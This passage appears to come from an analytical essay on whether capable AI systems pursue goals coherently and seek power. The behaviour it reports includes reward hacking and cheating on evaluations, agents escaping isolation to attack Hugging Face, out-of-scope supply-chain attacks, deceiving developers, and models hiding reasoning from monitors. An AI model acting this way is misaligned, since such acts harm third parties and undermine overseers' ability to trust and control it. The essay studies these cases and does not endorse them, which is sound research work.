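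## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes that a trained agent has one goal and keeps pursuing it in unfamiliar situations. Turner makes a similar assumption when he claims that the theorems are informative about planners with internal utility functions. If an agent's choices contradict one another, or if it wants different things in different contexts, it has no single ranking of outcomes for a permutation to rearrange. An old argument in AI safety is that more capable agents will have such a ranking, because contradictory choices waste resources and capable agents avoid waste.

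### The money pump

Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, put forward versions of this coherence argument. It relies on expected utility theory, in which an agent gives every outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Before criticising the argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah summarises it as the claim that any agent departing from the theory must be following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

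Cyclic preferences are the simplest case. Suppose an agent has an apple and 100 cents. It prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry and an apple to a banana, and it will pay one cent for each trade to something it prefers. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then the original apple for the banana and a cent. The agent now has 97 cents and the apple it started with. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one cent.

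No utility function over the fruits fits these preferences. The cherry would need a higher number than the apple, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the apple a higher number than the banana, which would make the apple's number higher than itself. A Pac-Man with such preferences would have no best fruit, so we couldn't predict his choice by asking which ending he ranks highest.

### What counts as a goal

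Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the function can depend on the entire history, including every trade. The agent that loses its 99 cents perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour, so coherence doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

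*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to connect them is to limit what the utility function can depend on. If only the agent's final possessions count, the fruit trader is no longer a maximiser, because it could have kept the apple and all its money. But the coherence argument doesn't justify this assumption about what the agent cares about. Similarly, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, most reward functions favoured survival when rewards depended on where the agent ended up, but not when they depended on its actions.

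Another way is to require the utility function to predict choices we didn't use to construct it. The function that assigns 1 to a single history fails this test because it doesn't predict what the agent would do if the trader offered a pear. A function that ranked outcomes and correctly predicted new choices would be much better evidence of a goal.

### Gaps in preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. The usual theorems prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. They don't prove that anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can violate this axiom without becoming exploitable.

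Suppose an agent has no preference between a cherry and a concert ticket, and still has none if someone adds a cent to either. (If it were merely indifferent, it would prefer whichever option came with the extra cent.) It might swap the cherry for the ticket, then the ticket for the cherry minus one cent, losing a cent without objecting to either trade. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent following this rule refuses the second trade, so nobody can drain its money this way, and its preferences remain incomplete.

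One reply is that the agent would still miss opportunities. Suppose it judges options by two standards and refuses any trade that makes things worse by either. One offer would raise its score on the first standard by 3 and lower its score on the second by 1, and another would do the reverse. If the two offers are equally likely, an agent that commits in advance to accept whichever one comes gains 1 on average by each standard. Both standards therefore give the agent a reason to commit, and afterwards it acts as though it weighs them against each other. The reply only applies to an agent that can foresee the offers and bind itself, and more capable agents are more likely to be able to do both. But missing an average gain is a milder failing than losing money for certain.

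The disagreement matters for shutdown because Thornley has proposed training agents to lack preferences between being shut down earlier and later. If capable agents tend to develop the preferences they lack, his proposal may become less reliable as agents become more capable.

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, rejects the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility. Thorstad cites Bales when he distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, and that many agents will pursue it. Inferring the second from the first usually assumes that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which Thorstad says may not be obvious. He adds that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Even a perfectly coherent agent might therefore turn down power that would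 help with most of its goals.

### Pressure to become coherent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments may identify a force that pushes advanced AI toward goal-directedness, even if they don't prove that it will be goal-directed. The force could come from training, competition or the agent's changes to itself, which wouldn't all have the same effect.

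As with shutdown choices, training does little to correct inconsistencies that rarely come up. If a fruit trader takes three cents from the agent in every episode, the agent has a steady incentive to learn to avoid the loss. If the trader appears in only one episode in 1,000, the agent loses an average of just 0.003 cents per episode. So training should make behaviour consistent in common situations, as judged by the training reward, but may leave contradictions in rare ones.

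Inconsistent preferences put a system at a competitive disadvantage only if somebody finds the inconsistency and exploits it, causing the system to lose money or customers. A company could also stop the losses with a crude rule against buying back anything the system has just sold, without changing the system's preferences.

Self-modification is closest to what Omohundro had in mind, since he argued that self-improving systems would try to make themselves rational. But an agent with cyclic preferences among an apple, a banana and a cherry can break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its favourite fruit will depend on which one it reverses. The risk of being money-pumped gives it a reason to adopt a ranking, but not any particular ranking. If capable systems become coherent this way, their goals will still depend on their training, their designers and the preferences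 they started with.

### Stated preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether larger language models have preferences that are more consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. The main experiments covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

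They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To compare $x$ with $y$, the utility model divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability that a language model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had held back. A utility function built from a single history would fail this kind of predictive test.

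Larger models were more consistent on almost every measure. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately, and these models' ratings of gambles were closer to the average of their ratings of the possible results.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some states as means to others. They described 20 simple processes in which one starting state was more likely than another to lead to a good result. As models got larger, the value they gave a starting state more closely matched the value of the results it was likely to lead to. The match was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

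Consistency in these answers is weaker evidence of a goal than it looks. A program that always chose the outcome that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and its utility function would fit perfectly. The method also averages over the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by showing that averaging greatly improves the fit. But the fit would also improve if the models simply had a bias towards one letter and averaging removed it. (They did find that the rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and long stretches of unrelated computer code.)

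The evidence that models act on their rankings is weaker. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. This rate increased clearly with scale, but the questions only tested what models said they would do.

The study supports the idea that more capable models rank outcomes more consistently, but it gives little support to the idea that every ranking is equally likely. Larger models' utilities became more alike, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If capable models converge on similar rankings, counting every permutation equally is a poor guide to their preferences. The largest models mostly gave unfavourable ratings to outcomes in which an AI had coercive power, while their moderate preference for non-coercive power didn't change with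 scale. However, larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The rankings were also fairly easy to alter. After the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 comparisons from a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which the model named its top-ranked option fell only from 36.6% to 30%. Developers may therefore be able to change what a model ranks highly without making it much less consistent, at least in a small model.

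### Effort towards a given goal

A model can rank outcomes consistently without making much effort to bring them about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured that effort by comparing what a model achieved with what it could have achieved if it had made full use of its abilities. If $R_\pi$ is the model's return, $R_0$ the return from random choices and $R_c^*$ the best return possible with the model's abilities, its goal-directedness is

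$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

Suppose random choices build a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would build 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. Any model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, whether it is weak or strong, so the measure is closer to bounded optimality than to ordinary regret.

The tests used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. In another, it had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. A third task also required moving the blocks, with random disturbances and distracting text, and the last combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues tested each of eight models on each ability separately, then ran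 10,000 simulations per task to estimate how well each model could have done.

Most of the models fell short. They all took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

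Goal-directedness was only weakly related to capability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at moving blocks when that was its only job but no better than other models at the full planning task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the same task but used nearly all of their ability. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the tests measured a fairly stable trait.

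These results are from the spring of 2025, and every task involved blocks. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the findings may not hold for today's systems. The tests also measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following a habit of brevity from its training, or pursuing a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with a misaligned goal may find it useful to behave well.

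The weak link between capability and consistent goal pursuit counts against a simple version of the claim that more capable training brings policies closer to optimal. Greater ability can lower a model's regret even if the model uses a smaller share of that ability. But developers have good commercial reasons to raise that share, since customers want systems that try hard. If they succeed, models will come closer to the optimal policy for the goal in the prompt, and that goal may be quite different from any goal of the model's own.

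### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a model with no stable goal should fail differently on different attempts. They divided the error on each task into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

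In the coding tests, an attempt scores 1 for each software test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore $p$, so a model that improves from 50% to 99% becomes more "incoherent" by this measure. With several tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread across them.

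| Pass rates on two tests | Average error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% and 99% | 1% | 99% |

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times on each question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference about shutdown.

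Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but had more inconsistent errors. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the inconsistency, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes it. Some questions may allow more plausible wrong answers when a model reasons about them at length.

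Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. On general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

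Some methods made errors more consistent. Averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged. Larger reasoning budgets helped slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. But an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the word "incoherent" is misleading if read in its ordinary sense. A model scores as highly incoherent when almost all of its error comes from variance, even if the error is tiny. Such a model may pursue its goal extremely well. The critique adds that in most comparisons by size, larger models' errors were equally or more consistent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. The critique also argues that a small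 network's bias in the imitation experiment reflects a lack of ability, not a wrong goal, so the result is weak evidence about superintelligent systems.

In the comments on the critique, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They defended the finding about length as very robust and argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Their revised summary calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

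The critics are right about the measure. It describes the errors that remain, but the power-seeking theorems depend mostly on what an agent does when it succeeds. A policy can therefore keep getting closer to optimal while variance makes up a growing share of its remaining error. Still, the finding about length is some evidence against the view that a stable hidden goal explains most failures on long tasks.

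Hägele and colleagues also make a prediction that partly supports the claim that more capable training closes the gap. They believe their own tasks rewarded roughly what the designers wanted, but they worry that if a training objective is wrong, the errors it causes will come to dominate as capability rises and other errors shrink. A model whose errors came mostly from its objective would be approaching the optimal policy for its training reward.

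### Reliability without an overall goal

One system can score differently on all three measures. In a simple example, a model has to pick the taller of two blocks, which are 9 cm and 8 cm tall, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. It can take four measurements of each block and average them, but it might take only one.

| | One measurement each | Four measurements each |
|---|---|---|
| Says it prefers the taller block | Always | Always |
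| Picks the taller block | 80% | 95% |
| Goal-directedness | 0.66 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence | 80% | 95% |

The model's stated preference is perfectly consistent in both cases. With more measurements, the model makes better use of its abilities and picks the right block more often, but a larger share of its remaining error comes from variance. *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can therefore report trends that seem opposite without contradicting each other.

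None of these measures tests whether a system has one goal across all its activities. Commenters on the Hot Mess critique disagreed about whether greater capability would produce one. Some argued that solving new problems requires a system to direct many steps towards the same goal, and that AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can. Another answered that a person gets better at each project without all the projects needing to serve a grand purpose.

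A more capable system could pursue each task more consistently without pursuing the same goal across tasks. For example, as a coding assistant that works for a hundred customers improves, it may pursue each job more steadily, notice more of its mistakes and waste fewer steps. Its behaviour on each job would then look more like an optimal policy for that job. But one customer may want a program deleted and another may want the same program preserved, so no single ranking of the resulting programs explains all its work. Following instructions is a consistent policy, but it doesn't favour any particular outcome until someone gives an instruction.

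This weakens the case for applying the theorems to the system as a whole, though they may still apply within a single job. An assistant halfway through a week's work can't finish if someone switches it off, and a better planner is more likely to notice this. Its reason to stay on lasts only until the job is done, unless the job has no natural end or the assistant has acquired a goal that outlasts the job.

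## What language-model agents do as capability and reinforcement learning increase

An agent that works steadily at a task may be pursuing what its customer wants or the score its developers use to judge its work. The same actions usually serve both aims. When the two aims require different actions, the agent's choice can show whether training has brought it closer to maximising the reward as written. Whether such an agent also seeks more power is a separate question, because the highest-scoring action might gain power, give it up or leave it unchanged.

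### Reward hacking in small environments

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a gap between the reward the designers wrote and the result they wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how it changes with capability. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated environments: traffic control, a city's response to COVID, blood-glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each faulty reward, called the proxy, and scored them on the true reward. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

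Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. For five of the nine proxies, they also earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but kept that driver from finishing the commute. For example, suppose 20 cars average 15 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 19 speed up to 17, the average rises to 16.15.

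A faulty reward didn't always lower the true reward. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's usual score. Larger networks did better on both, since a plane that survives longer earns points for passing more checkpoints. The type of capability also mattered. With a different *Riverraid* proxy, true reward didn't fall as networks grew, but it did fall when an agent trained for longer.

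The traffic result is good evidence that capability can bring a policy closer to the optimum for the reward as written. It also shows that behaviour can change abruptly as capability increases, since someone who extrapolated from the small networks would have expected the car to keep merging. But the reinforcement-history view explains the result equally well. Stopping on the ramp earned more reward in training, and the larger networks were able to learn it as a habit. To separate the explanations, researchers could redesign the road so that stopping lowers the average speed, then see whether the agent merges without further training. The agent also gained no power, because a car parked on a ramp has fewer options than one on the highway.

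### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do on software tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

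| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust, but the gap between them is informative. Counting cheating as success roughly measures how well the model does by the score as written, and counting it as failure measures how well it does at the intended task. The first figure is at least 24 times the second, so this model was far better at passing the tests than at doing the intended task.

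A defender of the gap-closing claim would say that the model is using its ability to raise its score, as a policy approaching the optimum for that score would. A defender of the reinforcement-history view would say that developers train such models on many tasks with automated tests, that some shortcuts probably earned reward before anyone blocked them, and that the model now repeats them whenever a task has a test suite. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

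Changing what the model believes about the grader could help distinguish these explanations. If researchers convinced it that the hidden tests no longer counted, a model seeking a high score would stop probing them, while a model with a habit of probing test suites would probably continue. Højmark and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind, which measures reward-seeking by instilling contrasting beliefs.

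### Cheating rates across model generations

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no trend of more capable models cheating more. We might expect such a trend if more capable models were simply better reward maximisers. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and rules, and used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke them. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model tried to at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

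| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The cheating rate fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and rose slightly with GPT-5.6 Sol, but chance could explain both changes. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the margin of error on the difference between any two of these rates is around four percentage points. The rates are lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases.

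AISI concluded that cheating depends a good deal on the details of training, including alignment training, and not on capability alone. This fits the reinforcement-history view, on which a model cheats if its training happened to reward cheating. But a flat trend doesn't refute the gap-closing claim, because penalising cheating in training changes the reward as written, and a better maximiser of the new reward would cheat less wherever it expected a penalty. Testing which view is right would require models of several sizes trained with the same method, and models of one size trained with different penalties. Comparing two companies' products can't settle it, since almost everything differs between them.

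AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. This looks more like habit than planning, although a model doesn't have to write down everything it computes. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In the most striking case, a misconfiguration by AISI had made a task impossible to solve. The model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI's security held and nothing leaked. When a task is impossible, every honest strategy earns nothing, so a model can get reward only by cheating.

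### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger incident at OpenAI also began with impossible tasks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another in an internal cybersecurity test found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

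In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026), for instance, reported in July that the models were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read a published description of the test, and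 they believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Many agents could have submitted the flag they already had, and OpenAI says that none of their further effort improved their scores.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that a note marks any important information OpenAI removed.

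The number of agents may have mattered as much as their individual tendencies. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is 86%, by the same calculation as for best-of-N selection. Once the board exists, the others need only find it. Communication can therefore make a rare behaviour common without further training, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

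### Score-seeking or habit

The incident is the closest real example so far of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group later. Such resources help with many goals, which is roughly what POWER measures. The agents also did this in a situation very different from their assigned tasks, by reasoning about what would help. On the gap-closing reading, stronger training produced agents that pursued a high score by whatever means they could find.

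An evaluation doesn't normally update the model, however, so the agents had no training reward to gain. If they sought a score, it was because of a goal they had learned. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents often helped their peers when this didn't particularly benefit their own task, and that some risked failing it. An agent that maximised its own score would have little reason to do this unless it expected something in return.

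OpenAI's examination of the training history supports the other reading. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training, which OpenAI believes grew out of other training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. In July the agents combined probing, persisting and cooperating, each of which had been part of the model's training.

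Behaviour also depended heavily on context. In OpenAI's later tests of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these tasks, using ChatGPT's production instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Most agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part, but some refused, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent told it to in a post. These differences are easier to explain with several competing influences than with one fixed ranking of outcomes.

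On balance, the training record favours the reinforcement-history view of where the behaviour came from. But this offers little reassurance, because several reinforced habits, in agents able to plan, led to a coordinated effort to gain unauthorised access. This could have happened even if theorems about optimal policies didn't apply to the agents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like the evidence in future cases to include whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it, and whether it emerged suddenly. One could go further and retrain a model without the episodes that rewarded probing. If the tendency to break into other systems disappeared, it was probably a habit built by those episodes. If it remained whenever a break-in looked useful, a more general goal would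 be a better explanation. An easier experiment would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted a passing score would then submit the flag and stop.

### Out-of-scope attacks in simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models that looked for supply-chain attacks in a simulated security test. In such an attack, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The test's rules did not permit these attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

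This is the clearest trend in the direction the gap-closing claim predicts, since each newer and more capable model did it more often. But the figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, shows how much that skill changed. The average success rate on one set of simulated scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On the easiest group of tasks involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63%.

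| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Implied attempts, with success rates of 27% and 59% | 23% | 49% |
| Implied attempts, with success rates of 14% and 63% | 45% | 46% |

If success rates in AISI's test resembled those on the simulated scenarios, Astra tried about twice as often as Sol. If they resembled those on the easy real-world tasks, the two models tried equally often, and skill accounts for the whole difference. Neither set of tasks closely matches AISI's test, so both estimates are only illustrative. AISI also found that Astra more often carried out other unsanctioned activities, including deceiving developers with fake identities, so skill is less likely to be the whole explanation.

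Astra completed such attacks only occasionally once AISI's instructions listed the local systems it could target and ruled out everything else. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, cites a rate of up to 12% when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope, presumably from a different version of the test. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

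AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so the rates don't describe the product customers use. AISI names the models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, because a model that suspects its targets are fake may behave differently. The instructions agents receive can also complicate such results. In an earlier AISI comparison of two test networks, which covered 122 runs with seven models, Sol took two unsanctioned actions, but OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access.

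Capability and training method also changed together between Sol and Astra, so the comparison can't show which changed the behaviour. A better experiment would give the same prompts to several saved versions of one model from successive stages of reinforcement learning, and count attempts separately from successes. It could also offer access that was no use for the assigned task. An agent that took this access too would be closer to seeking power in the theorems' sense than one that broke into other systems only when this helped to complete the task.

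### Tests in which the newer model behaves better

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite trend between the same two models. OpenAI ran the tests in this table without its usual safeguards.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
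| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

The planted-target test is especially relevant because it recreates the temptation behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in the surrounding test software. Reaching that flag took substantial effort, much like solving one of the easier problems. Astra left it alone and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and says it didn't build training environments to match it, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.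 The LessWrong post disputes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is better aligned, but it too includes a result in Astra's favour. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17% of simulated research runs, compared with 0.36% for Sol.

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right. A model might learn to leave planted flags alone and respect explicit refusals, but still interpret the scope of a security test too broadly. OpenAI says its result of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges.

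The improvement counts against any simple claim that more capable models will misbehave more. We would expect it from training procedures that are easier to steer, since developers can steer them towards restraint as well as power. The reinforcement-history view explains it equally well, because OpenAI penalised cheating in many settings and the resulting caution carried over to some new ones. A defender of the gap-closing claim could reply that a policy that is good at maximising a reward that penalises cheating would also avoid cheating wherever it might be caught.

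These explanations predict different behaviour when the model believes that nobody is checking. Restraint learned as a habit should mostly survive, but restraint that depends on the expected penalty should weaken. Testing this is getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. In June, METR had described Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. METR warned that much better behaviour from future models could be concerning if they had learned to avoid detection. Low rates of misbehaviour are therefore weaker evidence of restraint in Astra than they would be in a model that couldn't hide its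 misbehaviour.

### Gaining control when asked to

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another comparison, which AISI published in December 2026. Models had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems in a simulated company network with strong protections. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

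The conditions favoured the models because AISI had disabled their safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. More importantly, gaining control was the assigned task, so the result shows that these models can acquire this kind of power when instructed, but not that they tend to acquire it for their own purposes.

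Greater capability still matters for the theorems because it removes an obstacle unrelated to goals. In the five-endings example, the weaker agent went left because it couldn't find the better endings on the right. Similarly, until recently, AI models couldn't take over a well-protected network, so they had little to gain from planning to. For a model that can, many goals would be easier to achieve with the extra access. Whether it takes over a network depends on whether it has such a goal and on what its training taught it about permission.

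### What a shutdown test would have to separate

None of these comparisons tests the theorems' best-known prediction, that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. The Hugging Face incident provides indirect evidence, because Cotra saw several agents volunteer for experiments on behalf of the group and end their own runs early as a result. An agent with a strong drive to keep running wouldn't do that. But an agent that cared about a result the group could achieve without it might, and an optimal policy for that goal would too. To test the prediction for such agents, researchers would need to track whether the group's project survives rather than whether any one agent does.

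This pattern of agents gathering access but giving up their own runs resembles a result from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which *The Veto Variable* discusses. Gallow considered an agent with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but no bias towards the agent's own survival. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a few agents in one incident are not a sample of agents with random desires.

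An experiment in which a model disables an off switch would be hard to interpret by itself. The model might have a lasting goal, be trying to finish the job in its prompt, or have misunderstood which of two instructions took priority. It might also be repeating a habit of removing obstacles, which training on difficult tasks would tend to reinforce. Varying the setup would help distinguish these explanations.

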